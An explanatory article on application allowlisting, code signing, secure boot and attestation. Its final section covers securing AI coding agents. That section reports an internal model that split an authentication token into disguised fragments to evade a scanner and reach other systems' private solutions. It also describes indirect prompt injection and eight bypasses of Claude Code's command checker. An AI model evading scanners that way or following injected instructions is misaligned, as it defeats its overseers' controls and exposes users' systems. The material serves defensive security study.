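Administrators then turn on enforcement for a few machines, so that they can fix problems before they affect everyone. The Australian agency's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures with three maturity levels, gives an order for extending enforcement to more machines. Level one requires application control on workstations. Level two adds internet-facing servers, and level three adds all other servers and requires organisations to restrict drivers to an approved set. Many hosts in an AI data centre have no direct connection to the internet, so under this scheme they would be among the last machines to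 get application control.

Every organisation also needs a way to handle exceptions, because the list will sometimes block a program someone urgently needs. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend a formal waiver process for unusual cases. The Australian agency's June 2026 manual says that nobody should be able to disable or bypass application control except through local administrator accounts and emergency "break glass" accounts. Microsoft suggests that organisations consider whether to let users run a script that temporarily allows a blocked program. This would be convenient, but malware that tricked a user into running it might be able to use the same script.

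App Control has an option that automatically switches the policy from enforcement mode to audit mode if a driver needed to start Windows fails. This keeps the machine available but no longer blocks unapproved code, which is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It may still be the right choice where an outage would be worse than an intrusion. Sedgewick and colleagues similarly note that industrial control systems must keep working even during an attack. They urge careful testing, but add that these systems can be easier to allowlist because they run only a few specific programs.

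After the rollout, administrators still have to add new programs, remove old versions and examine the log of blocked launches, which may contain the first sign of an attack. At level two and above of the Essential Eight, the Australian agency also expects them to collect these logs centrally and validate the rules at least once a year.

### Does it stop intrusions?

The Australian agency calls allowlisting one of the most effective ways to protect a system. Sedgewick and colleagues say that it can stop most malware if configured properly, and that it can be "significantly more effective" than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware. These claims are plausible, but neither of these official guides supports them with measurements.

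In the early 2010s, the Australian agency estimated that four measures together would have prevented at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it responded to. The measures were application allowlisting, patching applications, patching operating systems and limiting administrator privileges. The estimate is better evidence than a general assurance because it refers to real attacks, but it was the agency's own judgement about past cases rather than a controlled test. It does not show how much allowlisting contributed, and it assumes that the attackers would not have tried something else.

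An organisation could use its own audit logs to estimate how many intrusions an allowlist would stop, but the estimate may be too high. If the policy would have blocked an essential program in 15 of 20 logged intrusions, enforcing it might have stopped fewer than 15. Attackers who meet no resistance have no reason to avoid unapproved programs, and some might have found another route if the policy had been enforced. A better test would enforce the allowlist on a random half of similar machines and compare how many intrusions succeeded in each half. Comparing organisations that use allowlists with those that don't would be misleading, because allowlists are most practical on centrally managed machines, which are probably better protected in other ways too.

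Any such test would also have to count attacks that need no unapproved file. CERT NZ warns that an approved application with a vulnerability gives an attacker an easy way in. Sedgewick and colleagues write that most allowlisting products check files in storage but do not ensure that code stays unaltered once in memory. Suppose an attacker sends the approved payroll program a malformed document that makes it execute the attacker's instructions. The program's hash and signature still match, so the allowlist has no unapproved file to block.

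## Code signing and the chain of trust

A publisher rule lets a computer run a new program before any administrator has seen it. The rule is only as reliable as the computer's evidence that the publisher signed the file. That evidence comes from a chain of signatures that begins with a key already on the machine and ends with the program. A similar chain can cover the operating system from the moment the machine starts.

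### How a computer checks a signature

Anyone can create a pair of keys and claim they belong to a well-known payroll company, so the computer also needs a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's name. Apple issues these certificates for its own platforms, but on Windows most publishers buy them from certificate authorities (CAs), companies that check an applicant's identity and then sign the certificate. One CA may sign another's certificate, and the chain of signatures ends at a root certificate, which the computer accepts without further evidence, usually because it came with the operating system.

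Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe how this works on Windows. Suppose the payroll company releases version 4.1 of its program. It signs the file's hash and also sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The company ships the program with its signature, certificate and time stamp. A customer's computer can then make four checks:

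1. It computes the file's hash and uses the publisher's public key to test the signature.
2. It follows the certificates up to a root certificate that it already accepts.
3. It confirms that the publisher's certificate is meant for signing code and was valid at the time of signing.
4. It finds out whether a CA has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawn it early.

People often keep software for longer than a certificate lasts, and a signature without a time stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. A time stamp keeps the signature valid indefinitely by showing that it was made before the certificate expired. The time-stamping authority sees only a hash, so it cannot tell whether the software is malware, and criminals also use the service.

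A CA can publish a list of the certificates it has revoked, or answer queries about individual certificates. Either way, it has to choose the date from which a revocation applies, which is difficult. Suppose the payroll company's certificate dates from January, a thief copies the private key in May, and the company finds out in September. If the CA revokes the certificate from September, any malware the thief signed and time-stamped over the summer stays valid. If it revokes from January, every program the company signed that year becomes invalid. May would be the best choice, but the company's own summer releases would still become invalid, and often nobody knows when the theft happened.

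Even a correct revocation has no effect until it reaches the customer's computer. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found distribution failures that left computers accepting revoked certificates. Someone has to bring up-to-date revocation lists to machines with no internet connection, which are common in secure facilities.

### Secure boot, stage by stage

All these checks work only if the operating system has not been tampered with. Malware that starts before Windows, known as a bootkit, can alter Windows to skip the checks. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by having each piece of software check the next one before starting it.

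The first check needs a *root of trust*, the key or circuit that a machine trusts without further check and from which all its other checks start. On a typical modern PC with Windows, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The processor runs code that its maker built into the chip. On many PCs, this code checks the firmware, the software on the motherboard that prepares the hardware, using a hash of the PC maker's key. The maker has burned that hash permanently into the hardware.
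2. The firmware checks the small drivers stored on add-in cards, such as graphics cards.
3. The firmware checks the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system.
4. The boot loader checks the Windows kernel and the drivers that Windows needs first.
5. The kernel checks other drivers as they load and, if an organisation has turned on App Control, ordinary programs too.

If an attacker alters the kernel, it fails the check in step 4. If they also alter the boot loader to skip that check, the boot loader fails the check in step 3, and so on back to the startup code built into the chip, which the attacker can't change remotely. The drawback is that the manufacturer can't change that code either. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw called checkm8 in the startup code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix it in phones it had already sold, although an attacker needed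 physical access to a phone to exploit it.

Steps 2 and 3 are known on PCs as Secure Boot, which combines an allowlist with a denylist. As Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains, the firmware stores databases of allowed signatures (DB) and disallowed signatures (DBX). It runs code only if the code has a match in DB and none in DBX. Anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key (KEK) can update both databases, and Microsoft has one on practically every Windows PC. The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, controls changes to the KEKs.

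### Attestation

Secure boot protects the machine it runs on, but it doesn't show anyone else what that machine has loaded. A bank might want to know this before it lets a laptop connect to its network. An unsigned report from the laptop would be weak evidence, because malware could send the same message as an uninfected system. *Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about the software it has loaded, which another machine can verify.

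On a PC, this is the job of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an isolated part of the processor. As the laptop starts, each stage computes the hash of the next before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM does not simply store these hashes. It has registers that start at a fixed value, and it updates a register *R* with each new measurement *m* by computing

*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old) followed by *m*)

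Software can add a measurement in this way but can't remove one or set the register to a value of its choice. If a bootkit runs third in the sequence, the second stage has already recorded the bootkit's hash. The bootkit can send the TPM false measurements from then on, but nobody knows how to find measurements that would return the register to the value a clean start produces.

The bank's server then sends the laptop a random number, so that the laptop can't replay an old answer. The TPM signs the register values together with this number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The laptop sends back the signed values with a log of everything it measured. The server checks that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, normally through a certificate that leads back to the chip's maker. It recomputes the registers from the log to check that the log is complete, and compares each entry with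 a list of reference values.

Those reference values are an allowlist of hashes, which the bank has to maintain. After each firmware update, it has to get the new values from the laptop's maker or record them from a machine it considers clean.

A compromised laptop might also pass the random number to a clean laptop and return the clean laptop's answer, so the bank needs to know which TPM belongs to which laptop. The measurements, like an allowlist's checks, describe software only at the time it loads, so they don't reveal an attacker who takes over an approved program later.

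### From signed web programs to public logs

Code signing became common in the mid-1990s, when web pages began to include small programs. Microsoft introduced its system, Authenticode, with Internet Explorer 3 in 1996, mainly for programs called ActiveX controls. Once a user accepted a control, it could do anything the user could. That year, a programmer named Fred McLain demonstrated the risk by using a genuine certificate to sign Exploder, a control that shut down the user's PC.

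The first version of Sun Microsystems' Java confined every downloaded program to a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to the user's files. From 1997, Java 1.1 let users give full access to programs from signers they trusted. Unsigned programs could still run, but only in the sandbox.

Game console makers wanted to control who could publish games and to prevent piracy. Nintendo's 1985 console checked each cartridge for a special chip, which identified the cartridge but did not check the game's code. Later consoles, including Microsoft's 2001 Xbox, checked digital signatures. Consoles became a severe test of signature checking because owners had the machines at home and plenty of time to attack them.

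The PlayStation 3 failed that test in 2010 because of a mistake in Sony's arithmetic. Its signature method needs a fresh secret number *k* for each signature, and Sony used the same one repeatedly. If *z* is a number derived from the file's hash, *d* is the private key, and *r* and *s* are the two published parts of the signature, then *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, in a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. Two signatures with the same *k* also have the same *r*, so subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and gives

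*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Anyone who knows *k* can compute the private key as *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*. Hackers did this and could sign whatever they liked without breaking into Sony's systems.

On PCs, signing first became compulsory for drivers, because a bad driver can take over the whole kernel. The 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, would not load unsigned kernel drivers. In 2016, Windows 10 version 1607 also required developers of new kernel drivers to have an extended validation certificate, for which CAs check identity more strictly, and to submit the driver to Microsoft for signing.

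Apple required a signature on every iPhone program, including other developers' apps when it opened the phone to them in July 2008. Secure Boot came to ordinary PCs with Windows 8 in 2012.

More recent efforts make signatures public and record how software was built. Sigstore, an open-source project that the Linux Foundation announced in 2021, replaces the developer's long-lived key with a temporary one. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as email, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer then signs the release, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log in which changes to existing entries can be detected. Someone who takes over the account can still sign malware, but a developer who watches the log can notice the entry. A build system can sign in the same way and add a statement of which source code it used.

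In 2017, Kim and colleagues proposed a public log of Windows signatures so that publishers could discover misuse of their certificates. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues still recommended more openness from CAs and suggested logs like Sigstore's.

### When the Secure Boot certificates expired

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011 and were on almost every Windows PC. They all expired in 2026.

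| Certificate | Expired in 2026 | What it approved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24 | Changes to DB and DBX |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27 | Other companies' boot loaders, and drivers on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19 | The Windows boot loader |

The second also matters to Linux users, because most major Linux distributions rely on Microsoft's signature to start on PCs with Secure Boot.

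Computers still started after the certificates expired. Firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a boot loader, because a PC's clock may be wrong. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary updates. But it can't receive new versions of the boot loader, additions to DBX or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process, so it becomes a little less safe each time somebody finds such a flaw.

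Replacing the certificates was a large job because they are in each PC's firmware, and updating a KEK requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Maruccia reports in *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years* that Microsoft called it one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem. Kundu reports in *Windows Secure Boot certificates set to expire in June* that Microsoft's engineers said before the deadline that all Windows 11 PCs made since 2024 already had the new certificates.

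Older machines did worse. Kundu reported in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell excluded models whose service life ended before 2026, and that HP's new firmware did not support PCs from 2018 or earlier. Some newer PCs had problems too. In July, Microsoft paused the update on certain models because of known faults, and HP said some of its PCs were getting stuck at a screen for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

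The June dates passed without a mass outage, but Microsoft was still adding PCs to the automatic rollout in September, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*. Microsoft had not published the number of PCs without the new certificates, so it is hard to judge how complete the replacement was. A PC that missed the June dates could still install the new certificates. Arden White of Microsoft (2026) called the expiry dates "hard deadlines" but said that the installation procedure would stay the same afterwards.

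### Where the chain has broken

Attackers have rarely needed to break the cryptography behind signatures, because stealing a private key is more direct. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies. One was Realtek, which had also signed a lot of legitimate software. Realtek's CA revoked the certificate from the date the malware was signed, which Kim and colleagues found also invalidated harmless files that Realtek had signed later.

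In 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Other criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them. To keep old hardware working, Microsoft had made an exception for drivers signed under certain certificates issued before July 29, 2015, regardless of when the drivers were signed.

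Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep the private keys for publicly trusted code-signing certificates in hardware designed to prevent copying, which makes the keys much harder to steal. An intruder who controls the computer attached to that hardware may still be able to use the key to sign malware, but only until the publisher shuts them out.

Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, exploited a weakness in MD5, an older hash function. A signature covers a file's hash, so it is equally valid for any other file with the same hash. Researchers already knew how to make two files with the same MD5 hash, but part of Microsoft's licensing system still used MD5 to sign certificates. Flame's creators obtained a harmless licensing certificate and constructed a second one with the same MD5 hash that could be used to sign code. They copied Microsoft's signature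 from the first to the second, which let Flame pass as a Windows update. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues consider such attacks to have been largely impractical since then.

In the attack on SolarWinds, which came to light in December 2020, intruders got altered code signed without stealing the key or breaking the hash function. They put a tool on the company's build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished program. When the server began to compile Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring networks, the tool swapped one source file for an altered version and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update, though the attackers exploited only a small fraction of them, including several US government departments. The usual allowlist rules would not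 have helped, since even an administrator who approved each file by hash would probably have approved the official update.

An earlier virus, Induc, spread in a similar way without targeting any particular company. It infected the tools for Delphi, a programming language, so that every program a developer compiled with them contained a copy. Kim and colleagues found it on 93,016 computers, of which only 180 were developers' machines.

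Other attacks exploit flaws in legitimate signed programs. A hardware maker might sign a driver that lets any program write to the kernel's memory. An attacker who already has administrator rights can install this driver on a victim's PC, even if the victim doesn't own the hardware, and use it to switch off security software. In 2020, ransomware called RobbinHood did this with an old driver from Gigabyte, a motherboard maker. Revoking the certificate could disable the publisher's other products, so Microsoft maintains a denylist of known vulnerable drivers, which Windows 11 has blocked by default since 2022. The list can't include a driver whose flaw is known only to the attacker.

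The same thing can happen earlier in the startup process. UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows* describes malware that installed an old Windows boot loader, which still had a valid signature but contained a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. Microsoft later let administrators add the boot loader's certificate to DBX, but most of them had to turn this on by hand, and the victims had not done so. Revoking the certificate more automatically could have stopped PCs and recovery disks that still used the old boot loader from starting. Even after the certificate expires in October 2026, firmware that ignores expiry dates will still accept the old boot loader until someone revokes it.

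### How often criminals obtain valid signatures

Kim and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is beyond the famous cases, using antivirus reports from Symantec's customers on about 70 million different files. Roughly one in 67 carried a signature. After removing adware and other merely unwanted software, they had 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and at most 10% of the labels suggested it was just unwanted.

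That left 325 malware files. In 136 of them the signature was malformed, usually because someone had copied it from another program. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. The researchers reasoned that a certificate used to sign both harmless programs and malware probably belonged to an honest publisher, and that one used to sign only malware had probably been obtained by a criminal who deceived a CA.

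| How criminals probably got the signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 72 |
| Infected a developer's machine | 3 |
| Applied in the name of a real company or person | 22 |
| Applied through a shell company | 5 |
| Unclear | 9 |

CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. The researchers estimated that about 80% of such certificates would remain unrevoked more than five years after they were first used to sign malware. The researchers also wrote to 23 publishers whose keys seemed to have been stolen. Eight replied, and five of them had not known about the misuse.

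The strict definition of malware makes these cases convincing but leaves many others out. With a threshold of five antivirus products instead of 20, the researchers counted 1,136 malware files. The sorting rule can also fail, because a criminal with a fraudulent certificate can sign a harmless program to make the certificate look stolen. Some criminals don't need to deceive a CA themselves, because they can buy code-signing certificates from underground sellers. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) examines four of the leading sellers.

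Zhao and colleagues studied a much larger set of 3.2 million signed files that at least three antivirus products had flagged. About 1.3 million were malware and the rest were unwanted programs. Most of the malware had invalid signatures, but 228,206 files were signed with 11,797 certificates from recognised CAs. CAs had revoked 17.6% of those certificates, compared with 24% in the earlier study. The collections differ too much to show that revocation got worse, but there is no sign that it improved much. About 40% of the 228,206 files still passed Microsoft's verification tool.

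They also found that a CA may be unable to revoke some certificates. A CA has to sign its list of revoked certificates, normally with the same key that it used to issue them. When the CA's own certificate expires, its rules may require it to destroy the key, and it can then no longer update the list. Time-stamped malware still has a valid signature after the expiry. Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for this problem.

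Both studies show that a gate accepting every valid signature is a poor allowlist. Neither shows what share of all signed software is malicious, since both started from files that antivirus products had flagged. A gate that accepts only a few named publishers is much safer, because it rejects certificates issued to unknown shell companies, and a stolen key is useful only if it belongs to one of those publishers.

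### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly this file (integrity), provided that the hash function is sound. If the CA checked the publisher's identity properly and the publisher kept control of the key, the signature also shows where the file came from (origin).

A valid signature shows who signed a program and that it has not changed since, but not what the program does. The Orion update carried a valid SolarWinds signature, yet it gave intruders a way into customers' networks. Reproducible builds can help detect this kind of attack. The publisher arranges the build so that the same source code always produces an identical file, and an independent party builds it again and compares the hashes. In the SolarWinds case, a rebuild from the original source on a clean machine would have given a different hash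 from that of the signed update.

But a matching hash shows only that the program came from that source code, which may itself be malicious. In 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found code hidden in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, that could let an attacker into Linux systems. The person responsible had contributed to the project for more than two years, become one of its maintainers, and signed the malicious releases with their own key.

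## Approved programs that run other code, from scripts to AI agents

An attacker often doesn't need a malicious program like the compromised XZ Utils releases, because many approved programs carry out instructions that they read from files, documents or a keyboard. An allowlist that checks only programs lets those instructions through, which is probably its main technical weakness.

### Scripts and macros

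Suppose an organisation approves Python so that its accountants can run one reporting script. The allowlisting software checks Python but not the scripts Python opens, so the accountants can now run any Python script, and so can an attacker who gets one onto the machine. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* acknowledges that many Python and Java engines don't check with App Control, and that approving such an interpreter means approving every script it runs.

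A gate therefore depends on the interpreter. Microsoft calls an interpreter "enlightened" if it checks each script with App Control before running it. App Control returns a result, but the interpreter has to enforce it, and interpreters do so in different ways.

| What runs the script | What happens to an unapproved script under App Control |
|---|---|
| Windows Script Host | It does not run |
| Microsoft's HTML application host | It does not run, and neither does an approved one |
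| PowerShell | It runs with restrictions, or does not run |
| Windows' older command prompt | It runs, but App Control checks each program it starts |
| Many Python and Java engines | It runs without a check |

App Control's log can be misleading because it records a script as "blocked" whenever App Control disallows it, even if the interpreter then runs part of it.

PowerShell, the shell that most Windows administrators use, has the most elaborate restrictions. A script can normally call almost anything in Microsoft's .NET framework, including functions that compile new code and run it in memory. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* explains that an unapproved script runs in Constrained Language mode, which stops it from compiling .NET code, defining classes or using most .NET types. Commands that a person types run in the same mode, since there is no file to approve. This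 compromise denies malware many of its usual tools and lets a simple script copy files without approval, but an unapproved script can also still delete files.

The restrictions can break legitimate scripts. Microsoft tells organisations to add allow rules for the PowerShell scripts in its own security product, Defender for Endpoint, because some features otherwise fail. The restrictions can also fail to apply, which is harder to notice because everything still works for users. Patch My PC's *Windows 11 24H2* (2025) reported that this version of Windows no longer applied Constrained Language mode correctly under AppLocker's script rules, so unapproved scripts ran without restrictions.

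Since 2025, Linux has had a standard way for interpreters to check with the kernel whether a script is allowed to run, but each interpreter's developers still have to add the check. Some code is also never saved as a file. Python, for example, can run a program taken from the command line or from another program's output.

Macros create the same problem inside documents. A macro is a small program stored in a document or spreadsheet and run by Word or Excel, which acts as its interpreter. Criminals have used macros to spread malware since the 1990s, often by persuading the recipient to click a button that enabled them. In 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Blocks VBA Macros by Default, Temporarily Shuts Down MSIX Protocol* reported that a simple click would no longer turn them on. Office applies this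 rule according to where the file came from, regardless of what the macro does. Many attackers switched to other attachments, such as disk images and shortcut files. Australia's Essential Eight treats macro settings as a separate measure from application control, which makes sense because approving Word does not control the macros in the documents it opens.

### Living off the land

Security researchers say that an attacker who uses programs already on the victim's machine is "living off the land". For example, an attacker can use MSBuild, Microsoft's tool for turning source code into finished software. MSBuild project files can contain code that runs during the build, so anyone who can supply a project file can run code inside a program that Microsoft signed. This is an intended feature that programmers rely on, but it means that an allowlist that approves everything from Microsoft also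 allows whatever code MSBuild runs.

Microsoft's answer is a denylist inside the allowlist, called the recommended block rules. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) describes a version that Microsoft compiled with outside security researchers, and Microsoft advises organisations to block everything on it that they don't need. *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* (paulberg, 2025) names PowerShell, MSBuild and one of the Windows script hosts among the programs that attackers can misuse. Old versions of BGInfo, a tool that displays system information on the desktop, also need blocking, but Microsoft has fixed the latest version, so an administrator can allow that one. According to Microsoft, levels two and three of the Essential Eight require the block rules.

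This denylist has the usual weaknesses, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) describes such a mistake in the version Microsoft suggested for AppLocker. A rule that should have blocked a program up to the highest possible version number, 65535, only went up to 65355, so it didn't cover copies with higher version numbers.

Even so, a denylist works better inside an allowlist than alone. An attacker can get past a deny rule based on a program's original name by changing the name with a free editing tool, and the altered copy will run if the machine has only a denylist. But the change also invalidates Microsoft's signature, so the copy no longer matches the allow rule on a machine that approves programs by publisher. To run it there, the attacker would need a path rule that allows programs in a folder they can write to.

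Programs that people need are harder to deal with. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* says that Smart App Control, the version for home users, enforces the block rules with a few exceptions for compatibility. Windows programmers often need MSBuild, even though an accountant can manage without it. A host in an AI data centre is usually there to run Python.

### Memory errors

An attacker can sometimes turn an approved program into an interpreter even if nobody designed it as one. In older programming languages such as C, the programmer has to make sure that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Suppose the payroll program reserves 100 bytes for an employee's name and copies in 300. The extra 200 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include a return address, the location where the processor continues after it finishes a function. An attacker who chooses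 those 200 bytes can send the processor to any code in the program's memory.

In the 1990s, attackers usually included their own machine code in the extra bytes and directed the processor to it. Modern systems prevent this by marking memory that holds data as non-executable. Attackers therefore began to reuse code the program had already loaded. In 2007, the computer scientist Hovav Shacham described a general method called return-oriented programming. The attacker searches the program and its libraries for short pieces of code that end with a return instruction, and overwrites memory with a list of their addresses. When one piece returns, the next one on the list runs. Shacham found enough pieces in the standard C library on Linux to carry out any computation.

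In such an attack, every instruction the processor executes comes from an approved file. The attacker supplies only the order of the instructions, as a list of addresses that is effectively a script.

Other defences make these attacks harder. Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where the useful pieces of code are. Some recent processors keep a protected second copy of each return address and stop the program if the two copies differ. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of the errors that these attacks exploit. An allowlist can help by blocking old program versions that have known errors, but it can't detect an attack under way.

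Some programs also create new machine code legitimately. A web browser translates the JavaScript on a page into machine code as the page loads, and that code is never in a file that a gate could compare with a list. Apple forbids most iPhone apps from generating machine code this way. On an ordinary computer, the gate has to let the browser run this code unchecked.

### When an AI agent writes the commands

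A coding agent makes the interpreter problem much worse. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in the payroll program. The AI model reads the source code and writes commands as text, perhaps to search the files, change a line and run the tests. The software around the model passes each command to a shell, which starts the programs. An allowlist of program files blocks none of these commands, because the shell, the search tool and the test tool are all approved.

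An attacker may control the model without the programmer's knowledge through indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a shared project, and the model follows them as if they were part of its task. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this the primary threat to coding agents. The guidance comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

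Many agents therefore have their own check, which compares the text of each command with a list. Commands on the list run at once, and any others wait for the user's approval. A command is harder to recognise than a file on an ordinary allowlist, because its text doesn't determine what it will do. Before a shell starts anything, it splits the line into words, replaces variables with their values, and may run one part of the line to obtain text for another. For example, *echo $HOME* displays the location of the user's home folder, not the word "$HOME". Each program then interprets its options by its own rules. A checker that reads only the original line has to predict all of this correctly for every command on the list.

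Claude Code's checker failed to do so in 2025. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, describes how he found eight ways to make it run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. Claude Code approved several commands by default because they normally only read data. Some of their options do more than that, so the checker also had a denylist of dangerous options and patterns. It went wrong in several ways:

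- The denylist was incomplete. For one command, it included some options that start another program but missed a different option that does the same.
- Git, a tool for tracking changes to source code, accepts shortened option names, and the checker looked only for the full name of a forbidden option.
- One text-editing command has a small language of its own, which includes an instruction to run shell commands.
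- The checker took a certain word to be the value of an option, while the program took it to be the name of another program to start.
- The shell could assemble a forbidden instruction out of variables that looked harmless when the checker read them.

The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-66032 in the public catalogue of security flaws. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) attributes it to errors in parsing shell commands and rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's input. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93. RyotaK reports that it did so by replacing the denylist with an allowlist, under which an option left off the list by mistake causes an unnecessary approval prompt rather than a security hole.

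The change of approach was sensible, but an allowlist of commands can also be wrong. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* describes an earlier flaw, in which an overly broad allowlist of "safe" commands let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), published after Anthropic changed its approach, concerns a failure to check changes of folder properly. The same file name can refer to different files in different folders, so the effect of a command can depend on the one before it. These reports suggest that command checkers are hard to get right. They don't show that Claude Code is worse than other agents, since a popular tool attracts more people who look for flaws.

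A capable model can get around a text check even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a secret string that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

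### Why a perfect checker would not be enough

Even with a checker that understood every shell command exactly, programmers would still want their agents to build and test software without asking each time, and the tools for those jobs are designed to run the project's code. Gregory describes several of these tools in *Allowlisting Some Bash Commands is Often the Same as Allowlisting All*. An agent that is allowed to edit files and run tests can put any instruction into a test and then run it. Some tools that only check code style load a settings file that is itself a program. Some development servers rebuild a project whenever a file changes, so the agent can get code to run by saving a file, without issuing a command.

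Gregory, an engineer at a company that sells security software, considers what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. He expects a list of commands to make unwanted actions less common, but found no good way to measure by how much. A list may help considerably against a model that makes occasional careless mistakes, but it offers much less protection if an attacker is supplying the instructions.

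Checking the code that a model writes has similar limits. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports a test of PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. The library filtered out dangerous operations, but the testers reached them through libraries that the approved ones had loaded. NVIDIA reported its findings in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released their first fixes in July, but in November NVIDIA showed that the filter could still be bypassed. The testers concluded that only isolation gave a reliable boundary. The maintainers also released an extension that runs the code in a container.

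The limits that Cohen and Evans proved for scanners also apply here. They matter more for an agent's gate than for an office PC's, because much of the code that the agent's gate must check was written seconds earlier.

### Allowing the code and restricting its effects

The alternative is to let unknown code run but allowlist what it can do to the rest of the machine and the network. This is closer to the original form of fail-safe defaults, which was about access to files.

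Operating systems make this possible because an ordinary program can't open a file, start another program or send data by itself. It has to request each of these from the kernel through a system call. In a sandbox, the kernel, or another layer that the program doesn't control, refuses requests outside a set of permissions. Any programs that a sandboxed program starts are under the same restrictions. NVIDIA recommends enforcing restrictions at this level, because agent software can inspect a command before it starts but can't control what the resulting programs do. The kernel receives the request to open a particular file after the shell has replaced every variable and the program has interpreted every option.

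A sandbox can restrict several kinds of effect:

- **Files.** The agent might have permission to read and write in one project folder and nowhere else. On Linux, a feature called Landlock can enforce this.
- **System calls.** Another Linux feature, seccomp, can refuse whole types of request, such as loading a driver. It sees the number of the call and its direct arguments but not the name of a file, because the name is elsewhere in memory and the program could change it after the check.
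- **Network destinations.** A proxy, a server that all the agent's traffic has to pass through, can forward connections to a few named addresses and refuse the rest.

Suppose the agent working on the payroll program installs a package (a ready-made component) that contains malware. Even if nobody has recognised the package as malware, the kernel stops it from reading the programmer's passwords, which are outside the project folder, and the proxy stops it from contacting its owner.

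An agent can escape a sandbox without breaking it by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs or takes instructions from. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to stop agents from changing any configuration file, even inside the project folder and even if the user approves. Computers also find a website's numerical address by asking a name server. An attacker can steal data by making the agent's machine look up a name that contains the data, so NVIDIA recommends using only trusted name servers. A flaw in the kernel can defeat restrictions that the same kernel enforces, so NVIDIA also suggests running the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

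Restrictions on effects don't protect anything within the permitted area. The malware in the example could still insert a security hole into the payroll program's source code, because the agent has to be able to change that code. If the programmer accepts the change without noticing the hole, the hole ends up in the finished product, which may have a valid signature.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

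The AI Red Team reported in 2026 on agents it had attacked over six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four weaknesses that recurred in the agents the team managed to exploit:

- People with no need to use the agent could give it instructions.
- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
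- The agent could read passwords or access tokens as plain text.

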